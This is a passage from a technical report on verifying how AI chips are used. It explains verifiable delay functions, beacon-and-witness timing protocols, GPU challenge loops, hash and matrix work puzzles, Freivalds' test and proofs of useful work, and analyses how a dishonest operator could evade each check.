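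Such a proof is about 8 megabytes, tens of thousands of times the size of a Wesolowski proof. The computation is also poorly suited to AI chips. In Condrey's tests, GPUs were 14 to 19 times slower than a consumer processor. If a GPU worked on a proof for 24 hours, a verifier would have to assume that an ordinary PC could have done the same work in under two hours.

### What a 24-hour proof certifies

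The paper by Yesmukhanov and Tlessova, published in September 2026, gives a measured speed from which to work an example. Their program ran at 142,413 steps a second on a computer with Apple's M4 chip. In 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds, it would complete:

142,413 × 86,400 ≈ 1.23 × 10¹⁰ steps

Suppose that the verifier follows the tenfold rule and sets the rate bound at 1,424,130 steps a second. The minimum delay is then:

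1.23 × 10¹⁰ / 1,424,130 ≈ 8,640 seconds = 2.4 hours

The M4 would have to run for ten days to certify 24 hours. At the same ratio, a proof that ran throughout the example cluster's 90 days of training would certify nine days.

Even a factor of ten may be too small. The M4 program used 512-bit parameters, and the laptop that Maleki and colleagues tested was about as fast with numbers twice as long. This suggests that better software would speed up the M4 considerably. The measured time also includes making the proof, and a prover can divide that work among many processors.

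Yesmukhanov and Tlessova warn that a benchmark of an ordinary laptop does not justify a bound on GPUs, FPGAs, custom chips or rented machines. They want the verifier to publish its calibration before it issues a challenge, including the exact program and settings, the hardware, the number of trials, the special hardware it allows for, and a conservative rule for turning measured speeds into a bound. Anyone with a faster machine could then show that the bound is wrong.

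### The precomputation problem

Even a correct rate bound does not show when the computation took place. Suppose the prover hashes a message, such as "our cluster was busy on 3 March", and uses the result as the VDF's input. The proof will be valid only for that message, but the prover could have chosen the message in January, computed the proof then and kept it until March. Having a server timestamp the proof on arrival does not help, because the timestamp records when the prover submitted the proof, not when it began work.

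The remedy is to make the prover include a fresh challenge in the input. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova set out a protocol with five steps:

1. **Release.** A public source of random numbers, called a beacon, publishes a signed record that contains a session number, a random value r and the time of release, t₀.
2. **Input.** The prover hashes together a label for the protocol, the session number, r, a hash of its message, the number of steps T, and a description of the VDF's settings. The result is the VDF's input.
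3. **Evaluation.** The prover computes the output and its proof, and sends them to one or more witnesses, each of which keeps a public log that it can add to but not alter.
4. **Receipt.** Each witness adds a hash of the answer to its log, with the time of arrival, t₁.
5. **Check.** The verifier checks the beacon's record and the witnesses' receipts, recalculates the input, verifies the proof, and compares t₁ − t₀ with the time limit.

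The random value in the input prevents the prover from starting early, the session number prevents it from resubmitting an old answer, and the message hash prevents it from attaching a finished proof to a different statement. For AI hardware, the message could be a commitment to the day's usage log.

The protocol moves much of the trust from the prover to the beacon and the witnesses. If the beacon leaks r a day early, the prover gets a day's head start. Maleki and colleagues suggest a threshold beacon such as drand, in which several operators must cooperate to produce each value. They also suggest accepting an answer only if a minimum number of independent witnesses recorded it in time, so that one dishonest witness cannot backdate it. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova add that witnesses are independent only if they have separate operators, clocks, network connections and signing keys.

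A regulator dealing with one company could send the random value itself and time the reply on its own clock, without these outside parties. Public records would be more useful to two rival governments that might later have to convince a third.

### The benchmark

Yesmukhanov and Tlessova timed the protocol's VDF at six delays, from 100 steps to a million, ten times each. A million steps took 7.02 seconds to evaluate and 0.012 seconds to verify. Verification took between 0.010 and 0.012 seconds at every delay. The program rejected a proof whenever the researchers altered its input.

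The apparent speed rose from 9,976 steps a second in the shortest runs, of 100 steps, to 142,413 in the longest, because each run has a fixed overhead that takes up a smaller share of the time in longer runs. A verifier who based a rate bound on the shortest runs would set it 14 times too low, even for the same computer. The test did not include a working beacon or witnesses, so it provides no evidence of how well they would resist cheating.

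### Two uses of the same inequality

Yesmukhanov and Tlessova designed their protocol to show that an answer came too quickly for a given class of machines. Their timing rule is:

t₁ − t₀ + ε < T / R

Here ε is a margin for network delay and clock errors. Suppose T is a million steps, R is the M4's measured speed and ε is half a second. The right-hand side is then 7.02 seconds. If a valid answer arrives after six seconds, the left-hand side is 6.5 seconds. If the records are genuine and the VDF is sound, somebody must then have a machine faster than the assumed bound. The researchers suggest using this test for timed competitions and for public claims about special hardware.

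To use a delay function as evidence of hardware use, the verifier assumes that no machine can exceed R sequential steps per second. A valid answer that requires T steps then implies that at least T / R seconds have passed since the release of the challenge r. If the answer arrives sooner, either the rate bound is wrong, or somebody leaked the challenge or falsified a record.

Neither inference reveals who did the computing. Both also fail if R is too low. In a competition, an ordinary machine would look exceptional. In a hardware check, a prover with a machine ten times faster than the verifier thinks possible could pass off 2.4 hours of computing as 24.

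### What a VDF adds to a clock

A verifier that sends a challenge at noon on Monday and receives the answer at noon on Tuesday can tell from its own clock that 24 hours have passed. The VDF adds evidence that some processor was working for part of that time.

A signed reply would not show this, because it proves only that somebody with the key was available for an instant. Maleki and colleagues found that one laptop core could sign replies for about 80,000 identities in two seconds. When they required a VDF output that took about 1.5 seconds to compute, each core could answer for only one identity in the same two seconds.

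In the example of the 24-hour proof, the verifier learns that a processor worked for at least 2.4 hours of the day. An M4 would have needed all 24 hours, but the verifier cannot distinguish it from a machine ten times as fast that was free for the other 21.6.

Monfared and colleagues propose VDFs for GPUs partly because they indicate whether the chip "sustained uninterrupted execution over time". In their scheme, the challenger sends a random value and a timestamp, times the reply, and raises an alarm if the average reply time exceeds a limit. The test detects interruptions mainly through this time limit, because a prover can stop halfway through a VDF, save the current number and continue hours later without changing the output. These pauses can total up to the time limit minus T / R.

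Shorter challenges break up the free time a fast machine could have, but do not change its proportion. With a new ten-minute challenge every ten minutes, the machine that is ten times as fast must work for one minute in each ten. The longest it could be free at a stretch is about 18 minutes, if it answers one challenge at once and the next at the last moment. Network delay makes very short challenges less precise. Maleki and colleagues calculate that allowing one second for delivery weakens the bound by 10% when the computation takes ten seconds.

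### Dating logs when the verifier is offline

If a state refuses to connect a sensitive data centre to a foreign verifier, inspectors might visit every 90 days and have no contact in between. They know when they visited, but they must rely on the prover for the dates of log entries written between visits. A chain of VDFs can limit how late the prover could have written an entry.

At the first visit, the inspector leaves a fresh challenge. The prover uses it as the input to a VDF that takes its machine an hour. It then hashes the output together with a commitment to that hour's log, and uses the result as the input to the next hour's VDF. After 90 days the chain has 2,160 links. The prover gives the inspector every output, proof and commitment. Maleki and colleagues measured verification times of 15 to 33 milliseconds per proof, so one computer could verify the whole chain in about a minute.

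The prover cannot begin a link until it has fixed the log commitments in all the earlier ones. Changing the log for day 30 would change the input to the next link, so the prover would have to repeat every step from there to the end. The commitment must therefore be at least as old as the minimum time needed to compute all the steps after it. It also cannot have entered the chain before the prover had time to compute the steps that precede it.

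How closely this dates the log depends on the rate bound. For a commitment that the prover says it made at the end of day 30, the possible dates are:

| Fastest possible machine | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Same speed as the prover's | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| 2 times as fast | Day 15 | Day 60 |
| 10 times as fast | Day 3 | Day 84 |

Under the tenfold rule, the chain provides little evidence of when any single entry was made. But it does prevent the prover from forging its logs the night before the inspection, because even a machine ten times faster would need nine days to produce a new 90-day chain.

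The early dates in the table arise because a fast machine can complete an hour's worth of steps in less than an hour. To get ahead in this way, the prover must commit to logs for hours that have not happened yet, which is easy if it intends to invent them. With only one more processor, a prover could also run two chains with different logs from the start and later hand over whichever suited it.

In *Decentralizing Permissioned Blockchain with Delay Towers* (2022), blockchain participants build lasting identities from a similar chain of VDF proofs. Maleki and colleagues point out that each input in that chain is the previous output, with no fresh public value, so a participant can spread the work out as it likes. The inspector's challenge prevents the prover from starting before the first visit, but the prover can still spread the work out as it likes over the 90 days that follow.

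Outside timestamps would help with both problems. *Witnessd* (2026) places a VDF between successive checkpoints of a record and sends a hash of the record to a timestamping authority or has it embedded in a Bitcoin transaction. Each VDF has only about a million squarings, which an FPGA like the one that solved Rivest's puzzle would finish in about 0.07 seconds, so a single VDF is evidence of very little elapsed time.

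If the data centre could send out one hash on day 30, the inspectors would know that the prover had fixed the chain up to that point by that day, and the latest possible date in the table would fall from day 84 to day 30. Bringing in a fresh random value on the same day would stop the prover from computing the rest of the chain before then. If a site allows neither, only the rate bound limits the dates between visits.

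## Running many delay functions on a GPU

Cryptographers design VDFs so that parallel hardware cannot speed them up. A GPU consists almost entirely of parallel hardware, so a single delay chain leaves nearly all of it unused. Squaring a 2,048-bit number by the usual method takes about 2,000 multiplications of 32-bit pieces, which several threads (separate streams of instructions) can share. However, the threads must pass partial results and carries to one another at every step, and beyond a certain number of threads this exchange takes more time than sharing the arithmetic saves. NVIDIA's *cuPQC-BigInt*, a library for large-number arithmetic on GPUs, assigns each number either to one thread or to several threads of the same warp, a group of 32 that run in step.

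The main server version of the H100 has 16,896 general-purpose cores. A chain that fills a whole warp uses 32 of them, about 0.2%, and no tensor cores. A 90-day chain on one chip of the example cluster would therefore occupy about one in five million of the cluster's general-purpose cores, and the verifier would learn nothing from it about the others.

Running one chain on each of 10,000 GPUs would provide little evidence of what the GPUs were doing. Maleki and colleagues found that an ordinary processor can run about one chain per core, so 157 server processors with 64 cores each could run all 10,000 chains while the GPUs trained something else.

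Monfared and colleagues instead start many independent chains on the same GPU at once. Each chain is still sequential, but together they can fill the general-purpose cores. Any other program that needs those cores then competes with the chains, and the verifier can look for the resulting delay.

### What the verifier can trust

The strength of a reply time as evidence depends on who controls the machine that replies. Monfared and colleagues consider four settings, two of which involve a trusted execution environment. This is an isolated part of a processor, designed to keep the operator's own software from reading or altering it.

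| Setting | What the verifier can rely on | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted host and GPU | Its own clock and the correctness of the answers | Everything the machine reports, since the operator may have changed the firmware or put a virtual GPU in place of a real one |
| Trusted execution environment on the host only | A protected program that creates challenges and records replies | What the GPU actually did |
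| Confidential computing on host and GPU | An encrypted channel between them and some protection for readings | How much of the GPU's capacity the operator used |
| Trusted host, untrusted GPU | A tamper-resistant server that issues and times the challenges | Whether the GPU is what it appears to be |

The researchers concentrate on the first setting because it is the most general and because others have repeatedly broken the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD processors. It is also the hardest setting for precise timing, since an outside verifier has to allow for network delay, while a trusted program in the same server can time the GPU directly.

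### The challenge loop

The test repeats the same exchange for a fixed number of rounds:

1. **Challenge.** The verifier generates a random value, or salt, for each chain. It starts its timer and sends all the challenges in one batch.
2. **Computation.** The GPU runs the chains side by side, with a set number of threads for each.
3. **Reply.** The GPU hashes all the outputs together and returns the single combined hash.
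4. **Timing.** The verifier checks the hash and subtracts an allowance for network delay from the time taken. If the hash is correct, it adds the result to a running total.
5. **Decision.** After the last round, the verifier divides the total by the number of valid rounds, and accepts if the average is no more than a limit τ.

The limit on the average time per batch is τ = 1/λ, where λ is the lowest acceptable number of batches per second. For example, a verifier that sets λ to 0.1 accepts an average of up to ten seconds per batch.

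Two details would help a dishonest prover. The loop leaves wrong answers out of the average, so a prover that was too busy to answer could send a meaningless hash without penalty. The verifier needs a separate rule that counts a wrong or missing answer as a failure. The average also allows fast rounds to make up for slow ones. If the GPU can finish a round in eight seconds and the average must be at most ten, 55 fast rounds out of 60 leave 32 seconds for each of the other five. A time limit on each round would prevent this.

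### Checking the combined hash

The combined hash is only 32 bytes long, and a mistake in any chain changes it completely. The verifier needs every output to check it. One way to get them is to recompute them all, which would take a second GPU for each GPU being tested.

The verifier can instead keep the factors of N and use the time-lock puzzle's shortcut. For 256 chains of about a million steps, the GPU does 268 million squarings, while the verifier needs fewer than a million multiplications, which take one core of a server processor about a second.

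A verifier without the factors needs proofs, and in another passage Monfared and colleagues have the GPU return the outputs with their proofs. The two descriptions would be consistent if the GPU first sent the hash, which commits it to the outputs and stops the clock, and then sent the outputs and proofs. Time spent on the proofs would then not affect the measurement.

### One proof for the whole batch

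The verifier could check 256 Wesolowski proofs separately, but the researchers give an equation that covers them all. Chain i has a starting number gᵢ, an output yᵢ, a proof pᵢ and a remainder rᵢ, and all the chains share one N. Both sides hash N, the session's identifier and every chain's start, output and length. From this hash they derive a single prime ℓ and a random-looking coefficient aᵢ for each chain. With C chains, the combined proof is:

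P = p₁^(a₁) × p₂^(a₂) × … × p_C^(a_C) mod N

The verifier accepts the batch if:

P^ℓ × g₁^(a₁r₁) × … × g_C^(a_C r_C) = y₁^(a₁) × … × y_C^(a_C) mod N

The batch equation comes from raising each chain's check, pᵢ^ℓ × gᵢ^(rᵢ) = yᵢ, to the power aᵢ and multiplying the resulting equations together.

The toy chain with N = 77 went from 4 to 16 in five squarings and, for ℓ = 7, had the proof 25 and the remainder 4. Suppose a second chain starts at 9 and runs 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4. Its output is 4, and its proof is 9⁴ mod 77 = 16. With coefficients of 2 and 3, the combined proof is 25² × 16³ mod 77 = 58, and both sides of the equation equal 60.

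Without the coefficients, the verifier would check only the product of the outputs, here 16 × 4 = 64, so a prover could replace the whole batch with one chain. The prover could multiply the two starting numbers to get 36 and square that five times, which gives 64, 15, 71, 36 and 64. It could then report any two numbers whose product is 64, having done half the work. With 256 chains, it would do less than half a percent of the work. The coefficients prevent this because the prover learns them only after it has fixed every output.

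The batch equation saves work for both the verifier and the prover. The verifier can calculate the many powers together, using standard methods that share the squarings. If all the chains have the same length, the prover can produce P as a single Wesolowski proof for the combined starting number, instead of making 256 proofs and combining them.

### Whether many chains cost more than one

A VDF's sequentiality applies to a single input, so it does not rule out a method that computes 256 outputs with much less than 256 times the computation needed for one. Such a method would make it easy to imitate a busy GPU. Maleki and colleagues therefore separately assume that no such saving is possible, and they call this assumption "no batching".

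Hashing a salt to get each starting number rules out the simplest saving, which is to multiply known outputs together to get new ones.

Knowledge of the group's order is a greater danger for the GPU design because all the chains use the same N, so anyone who learned its factors could skip every chain on every GPU. Maleki and colleagues avoid this by giving each challenge its own class group. This lets them prove that batching does not help an attacker who uses only the group's basic operations, but they say the proof would not work in a single shared group.

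They also looked for savings in practice and found none. One laptop core took 194 seconds to compute 1,000 chains, about 970 times as long as it took for one. This is evidence about existing software and does not rule out a better algorithm. If somebody found a way to compute ten chains with the processor time now needed for one, the minimum processor time a batch could prove would fall by a factor of ten.

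### The experiments on a T4

Monfared and colleagues timed their delay functions on an NVIDIA T4, a small data-centre GPU with 16 GB of memory. In the first experiment, they ran 256 chains at once and timed 100 batches at each of several chain lengths. The time grew almost in proportion to the number of steps and varied little between runs of the same length. Solving times for the hash puzzles in the same paper vary much more, because finding a solution depends on luck, so a verifier would need many more puzzles to detect a slowdown of the same size.

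The researchers also varied the number of chains from 16 to 4,096. At first, adding chains raised the number the GPU completed per second, but the gains soon diminished. Once the GPU was full, the time for a batch rose nearly in proportion to the number of chains. A verifier needs to use enough chains to fill the GPU, because a GPU with spare cores could run something else without delaying its answer.

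The researchers calculated utilisation by dividing each result by the best rate that their own program achieved. Utilisation of 100% therefore means that the program matched its own best rate on this chip, and a more efficient program might still run faster.

In the next experiment, they ran language models on the same GPU while it worked on chains of about a million steps. (The text gives the number of chains as 256, but a caption gives 128.) They compared a GPU with no model to one running TinyLlama (about 2 GB of memory), Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) or a version of Llama 2 (12 GB). The models delayed the answers by different amounts, because some run mainly on tensor cores and others use general-purpose cores more. The researchers conclude that the timing of the chains is highly sensitive to competition for general-purpose cores.

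The experiment ran under cooperative conditions: the models were answering prompts rather than training, and nobody tried to hide them. An honest host read the times from the GPU's own event timers, so the experiment did not test the case where the verifier can trust neither the host nor the timers. The researchers ran their matrix puzzles and memory tests on H100s, but they measured the reported slowdown for delay functions on the much smaller T4.

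### What a late answer means

A late answer suggests that something else is using the GPU. The test is most informative when the prover has declared a GPU idle, because the verifier can measure in advance how long an idle GPU of that model takes. An on-time answer shows that the general-purpose cores were available to the chains during that round.

If the prover has declared the GPU busy, the verifier has to know how quickly the GPU answers while running the declared model, and look for any delay beyond that. The test also slows the declared work. In separate ten-minute trials with language models running throughout, some of them too large for a T4, continuous delay functions noticeably reduced how much text the models produced per second, and raised the GPU's power draw and memory use.

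A late answer can also have innocent causes. A GPU lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot or reaches its power limit, and network traffic or the scheduling of other programs can delay a reply. The verifier would need to know how often such delays happen before it could treat lateness as evidence of a breach.

An answer that arrives on time is even weaker evidence, because a prover can pause its hidden job when a challenge arrives and resume it after answering. If a batch takes eight seconds and the verifier sends one every minute, the hidden job can run for 52 seconds of each minute, or 87% of the time. Sending challenges at random moments does not prevent this, because the prover only has to react when one arrives. Sending them back to back would leave no gaps, but the GPU would have little capacity for its declared work.

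The prover can also gain time by writing faster software than the verifier's. If the verifier sets the time limit using a program that takes ten seconds per batch, and the prover's program takes eight, the prover has two seconds of every round for other work. The verifier must therefore know the fastest possible program for each GPU model, much as it needs a sound bound on the rate of a single chain.

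Even a perfectly timed test would measure activity in the general-purpose cores, whereas AI work happens mostly in the tensor cores. A hidden AI job would still slow the chains somewhat, because it needs the general-purpose cores for some calculations and shares the chip's power and memory with the chains. But an operator could try to write the job to interfere as little as possible, and the experiments did not test this. The matrix puzzles in the same paper use the tensor cores directly.

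### Unmeasured error rates

Monfared and colleagues do not measure how often their tests would flag an honest prover or miss a dishonest one. They show that timings with and without other work differ visibly, but they define no formal threshold for telling them apart and leave a theory of detection to future work.

Small error rates would matter in a large cluster. One test per GPU per hour over the example's 90 days would be 21.6 million tests. If one honest answer in a thousand came late by chance, the verifier would have 21,600 false alarms, or 240 a day. The verifier could wait for several late answers in a row before acting, but a single overheated server might produce a run of late answers too.

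The researchers say that their measurements do not provide "cryptographic proof of correct execution". VDF outputs can have cryptographic proofs, but these show only that the outputs are correct. Any conclusion about what else the GPU was doing is a statistical inference from the timing of correct outputs.

Reply times may also reveal more than the prover wants to share, since a large model delays the chains differently from a small one. The researchers suggest padding the replies or adding random delays, but either would also obscure the timing differences the verifier is trying to measure.

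### Answering from other machines

All of this assumes that the GPU under test runs the chains itself. A correct output does not show where the squarings took place, and other machines can also do them quickly. The desktop processor that Fabrot used on Rivest's puzzle did about 780,000 squarings a second with a 2,048-bit N. At that speed, a chain of about a million steps takes 1.3 seconds, and 64 such cores would finish 256 chains in about five seconds. These times cannot be compared directly with the T4's, because Monfared and colleagues do not give the size of their N.

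*Scalable Time-Lock Puzzles* (Abadi, Grigor and colleagues, 2023) presents a protocol for outsourcing such calculations. A computer too slow to solve its own time-lock puzzles passes them to helpers, which may have specialised hardware and are paid only if they deliver correct solutions by a deadline. The paper reports tests of the protocol with up to 10,000 puzzles and names VDFs as another application.

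Monfared and colleagues rate the difficulty of outsourcing as medium for delay functions and high for their hash puzzles and memory test. They argue that groups of ordinary processors have too little parallel capacity and lose time communicating. The argument about communication is weak because the chains are independent, so the machines do not need to exchange anything until the end. With a 2,048-bit N, the outputs of 256 chains total only 64 kilobytes.

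The argument about capacity is stronger. With 2,048-bit numbers, a V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, can do modular exponentiation about 22 times as fast as a 20-core server processor of the period. Replacing one fully loaded V100 would take about 440 such cores, and replacing 10,000 V100s would take more than four million. Few operators could hide that many cores. The H100 is faster than the V100, so replacing H100s would take even more.

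Besides ordinary processors, an operator could also answer with older or cheaper GPUs that are poor at training large models but good at whole-number arithmetic. Special-purpose chips would be better still. A chip that met Supranational's target of 2 nanoseconds per squaring could run 256 chains of a million steps one after another in about half a second. Monfared and colleagues propose a GPU-model fingerprint for their memory test, intended to make it harder to substitute a different GPU model, but their delay functions do not include it.

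The verifier can make outsourcing more expensive by choosing the number and length of the chains in a batch. Longer chains favour the machine with the fastest single core, which is unlikely to be a GPU, while adding more chains favours machines with many cores. A verifier that wants only a large GPU to be able to answer in time should therefore send a great many short chains. The test then depends much more on the total number of squarings per second than on the order in which the GPU performs them.

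## Puzzles that measure parallel work

A verifier that mainly wants to know how many operations a chip performs per second can set a work puzzle instead of a sequential chain. Solving the puzzle takes many independent attempts, which any number of processors can share, so a GPU can use all its cores on it.

Work puzzles are much older than VDFs. Dwork and Naor proposed them in 1992 as a defence against spam. An email would go through only if the sender's computer had done a moderately hard calculation. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) traces the idea to a 1997 scheme based on hash functions, and then to Bitcoin, whose miners compete to solve such puzzles. Monfared and colleagues adapted the idea to test GPUs.

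### The hash puzzle

The verifier sends a random salt and a target number. The prover looks for a value x such that the hash of the salt and x, read as a number, is below the target. Nobody can predict a hash without computing it, so the prover can only try values of x until one works. The verifier checks the answer with a single hash.

The target sets the difficulty. With a 256-bit hash and a target of 2²³⁶, about one attempt in a million succeeds, and a GPU that makes 100,000 attempts a second needs about ten seconds on average. Individual times vary widely, though. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the GPU makes R attempts a second, the chance that it is still searching after t seconds is:

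(1 − p)^(Rt) ≈ e^(−λt), where λ = Rp

This is the exponential distribution, and λ is the average number of solutions per second. When the average time is ten seconds, one puzzle in ten takes about a second or less, and one in twenty takes more than 30 seconds.

The distribution is also memoryless. A GPU that has searched for 30 seconds without success still needs ten more seconds on average, because failed attempts don't make later ones more likely to succeed. A prover can therefore pause the search to run something else and delay it only by the length of the pause.

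Since the attempts are independent, the rates of different processors add up. Ten GPUs solve a puzzle ten times as fast as one, but they would compute a single VDF no faster than one. The solution does not show how many machines took part, because a hundred GPUs that each spend 1% of their time on the puzzles produce the same pattern of answers as one GPU working on them full-time.

The verifier has to send a new salt after each solution, or the prover could work on later puzzles in advance. It must also account for special-purpose hardware, such as the chips Bitcoin miners use, which only compute hashes. Monfared and colleagues therefore chose Argon2id, a hash function that needs a block of memory for each attempt (1 megabyte in their tests). GPUs have fast memory and can run many such attempts at once, while a hashing chip with little memory loses most of its advantage.

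### Testing for a minimum rate

A single solving time says little about a GPU's speed, so the verifier adds up many. Suppose that it wants to know whether the GPU produces at least λ_min solutions a second. The sum S of n independent exponential times follows a Gamma distribution. Multiplying S by 2λ turns this into a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, for which statisticians have published tables. A verifier that is willing to fail 5% of the provers working at exactly the required rate accepts if:

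S ≤ χ² / (2λ_min) + n × t₀

Here χ² is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared variable, and t₀ is an allowance for network delay on each puzzle.

For 20 solutions, the table gives 55.8. Ignoring network delay, the sum may then be as large as 27.9/λ_min, while its expected value is 20/λ_min. The average solving time may therefore be 1.39 times the expected time. A chip that works at 72% of the required rate has an average of about that length, so it passes about half the time. More solutions give a sharper test:

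| Solutions | Time needed at 10 seconds each | Longest average accepted | Speed that passes half the time | Chance that a chip at half speed passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 minutes | 1.39 × expected | 72% | 7% |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 1.17 × expected | 85% | under one in a million |
| 400 | 67 minutes | 1.08 × expected | 92% | practically none |

Twenty solutions are enough to catch most provers that have diverted half of a chip, but not enough to catch one that has diverted a tenth. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of solutions, so reducing it to 1% would take about 27,000 solutions, or 75 hours of continuous work.

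A prover would solve easier puzzles faster, but could then exploit the verifier's allowance for network delay. If a puzzle takes 0.1 seconds on average and the verifier allows another 0.05 seconds for network delay, a prover with a nearly instant connection can work at about two-thirds of the required speed and still pass.

The simpler rule in the team's challenge loop suits VDFs better than hash puzzles because it allows no margin above 1/λ_min for bad luck. With 20 hash puzzles, a prover working at exactly the required rate would fail that rule nearly half the time.

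The verifier can instead fix the length of the test and count the solutions, which follow a Poisson distribution. Monfared and colleagues recommend a test long enough that the expected count is at least ten. A verifier that expects ten solutions and tests at the 5% significance level has to accept a count as low as five.

### The matrix puzzle

Hash puzzles run on a GPU's general-purpose cores and use its memory, so, like delay chains, they largely miss the tensor cores. Monfared and colleagues designed another puzzle in which each attempt is a large matrix multiplication:

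1. **Seed.** The verifier sends a fresh seed. The prover hashes it repeatedly, which gives one new value for each attempt.
2. **Matrices.** The prover expands that value into two matrices, A and B, each with n rows and n columns of random-looking numbers.
3. **Multiplication.** The tensor cores compute the product, C = AB.
4. **Hash.** The prover hashes the seed, the attempt's value and C together. If the result is below the target, it sends C and the number of the attempt. If not, it moves on to the next value.

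The seed determines the matrices, so the prover cannot choose ones that are easy to multiply. At difficulty d, one attempt in 2^d succeeds on average, and the solving times are again exponentially distributed.

In their H100 experiments, the researchers used n = 32,768 and a difficulty of 10. Multiplying two such matrices takes n³ multiplications and about as many additions:

2 × 32,768³ ≈ 7.0 × 10¹³ FLOP

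At difficulty 10, the prover needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An H100 running at its peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take about 73 seconds. Real times would be longer because no program reaches the peak and the chip also has to generate the matrices and hash every product.

At 73 seconds each, 20 solutions take 24 minutes and 400 take about eight hours. A lower difficulty would speed up the test, but the prover would have to send matrices more often. With 32-bit entries, C takes up 4.3 gigabytes, so one solution from every GPU in the 10,000-chip example cluster would come to 43 terabytes. Using smaller matrices, with n = 8,192 and a difficulty of 16, keeps the expected work the same but shrinks C to 268 megabytes.

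The paper also describes a version that does not depend on luck, in which the prover performs a set sequence of multiplications and the verifier times the whole sequence. This would take nearly the same time on every run, so the verifier would need far fewer rounds. However, the verifier would have to check many products, or a random sample of them, whereas in the puzzle it checks only the winning one.

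### Freivalds' test

A test devised by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds lets the verifier check C much faster than by repeating the multiplication. The verifier picks a random vector r, a column of zeros and ones, and multiplies it by B and then by A. It also multiplies r by C. The two results are the same if C = AB, but if C is wrong anywhere, they differ for at least half of all possible vectors.

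For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover sends a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), the verifier calculates Br = (11, 15) and then A(Br) = (41, 93). But Cr is (41, 94), so the verifier rejects the answer. With r = (1, 0), both results would be (19, 43) and the verifier would miss the error.

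Each round needs three matrix-vector multiplications. For n = 32,768, five rounds take about 1/2,200 of the work of one full matrix product, and less than a two-millionth of the work the prover is expected to do.

Monfared and colleagues used five rounds, which give a wrong product up to a 1 in 32 chance of passing. This is too high, because a prover could multiply once and then repeatedly alter one entry of C until the hash fell below the target. About 3% of such answers would pass, with roughly a thousandth of the matrix work. Forty rounds would cut the chance to one in a trillion and still take less than half a percent of the computation needed for one product.

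### Rounding error

Freivalds' test assumes exact arithmetic, but tensor cores usually work with floating-point numbers, and their rounding depends on the order in which they add the terms. Two honest calculations of the same product can therefore differ slightly. Monfared and colleagues, who multiplied 16-bit floating-point numbers in their experiments, say that a verifier of such products should accept any difference below a small tolerance.

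A tolerance lets a prover cheat in this puzzle. The hash depends on every digit of C, but the check now accepts small errors, so a prover can change the last digits of an entry and still pass. It could compute one product and then try about a thousand tiny changes until the hash fell below the target, skipping the other 1,023 multiplications. If it changed only the final entry, most hash functions would let it reuse nearly all of the earlier hashing, so each try would take almost no computation. More rounds of Freivalds' test would not catch this, because the altered product is within the tolerance.

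The remedy is exact arithmetic, in which every pair of matrices has only one acceptable product. The researchers mention working modulo a large prime, but tensor cores are not built for that. Many can multiply 8-bit integers and add the results in 32 bits, which is also exact. At n = 32,768, the largest possible total is 128 × 128 × 32,768, or about 537 million, which is below the 32-bit limit of 2.1 billion. A verifier that uses integers has to recalibrate its time limits because 8-bit operations run faster.

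### Tests alongside language models

Monfared and colleagues ran both puzzles on GPUs that were also running language models. On a T4, they first timed 1,000 hash puzzles with no model running and found the exponential pattern the theory predicts. They then timed 300 puzzles with no model, 300 with TinyLlama and 300 with the larger Qwen2.5-7B. TinyLlama delayed the solutions moderately, and Qwen delayed them more.

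With 300 solutions, there is a 5% chance that luck alone raises the average solving time by about 10% or more. A hidden job that slowed the puzzles by less than 10% would probably go undetected.

The matrix puzzles ran on an H100, and larger models again caused longer delays. The models that relied most on tensor cores slowed the puzzles most. This sensitivity to tensor-core use is the puzzles' main advantage over delay chains, which respond to a model's work on the general-purpose cores. As in the delay-function tests, the models were answering prompts and nobody was trying to hide them.

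The paper is inconsistent about how hard it would be to send the matrix puzzle to other machines. It rates the difficulty as very high in the text but medium in the comparison table, below that of the hash puzzle. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) provides some evidence from a similar puzzle that uses 8-bit integers. Basu wrote a program to solve it on several kinds of hardware, and an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, was about 2,200 times as fast as an eight-core server processor. A specialist could probably make the processor's simple program much faster, but ordinary processors are clearly poor substitutes. Other GPUs are good substitutes, and AMD's MI300X was nearly four times as fast as the RTX 3090. A solution is therefore evidence of matrix hardware, but not of a particular make.

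### The cost of continuous puzzles

In Monfared and colleagues' trials, continuous puzzles slowed language models and increased power draw and memory use, as continuous delay functions did. The researchers suggest that matrix puzzles can use less power than hash puzzles because tensor cores are more efficient, but they still rate the power use as high. At n = 32,768, the three matrices take up about 8.6 gigabytes, more than a tenth of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100.

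Occasional tests take much less computing time. If each H100 in the example cluster had to produce 20 solutions a week at difficulty 10, this would take about 0.2% of its time. At 400 solutions a week, it would take nearly 5%. Over 90 days, the higher rate would use about a million of the cluster's 21.6 million chip-hours and, at an H100's maximum power of 700 watts, about 730 megawatt-hours of electricity.

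But an occasional test covers only the hours when it runs, and testing continuously would use capacity that the owner needs for its own work.

### Proofs of useful work

This overhead would largely disappear if the owner's matrix multiplications could serve as the puzzle attempts. Komargodski and colleagues call such a scheme a proof of useful work. Running a separate puzzle alongside the useful task does not qualify, because a prover could skip the task and solve the puzzle with less computation.

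In their scheme, called cuPoW, the prover starts with two matrices that it wants to multiply anyway:

1. **Commitment.** It hashes a fresh challenge together with A and B.
2. **Noise.** From that hash it derives two noise matrices, E and F, and adds them to get A + E and B + F.
3. **Multiplication.** It multiplies the noisy matrices in small square blocks, called tiles. As it adds up the products of the tiles, it hashes the running totals. If a hash is below the target, the prover has a certificate of work.
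4. **Noise removal.** It subtracts AF + E(B + F) from the noisy product, which leaves AB.

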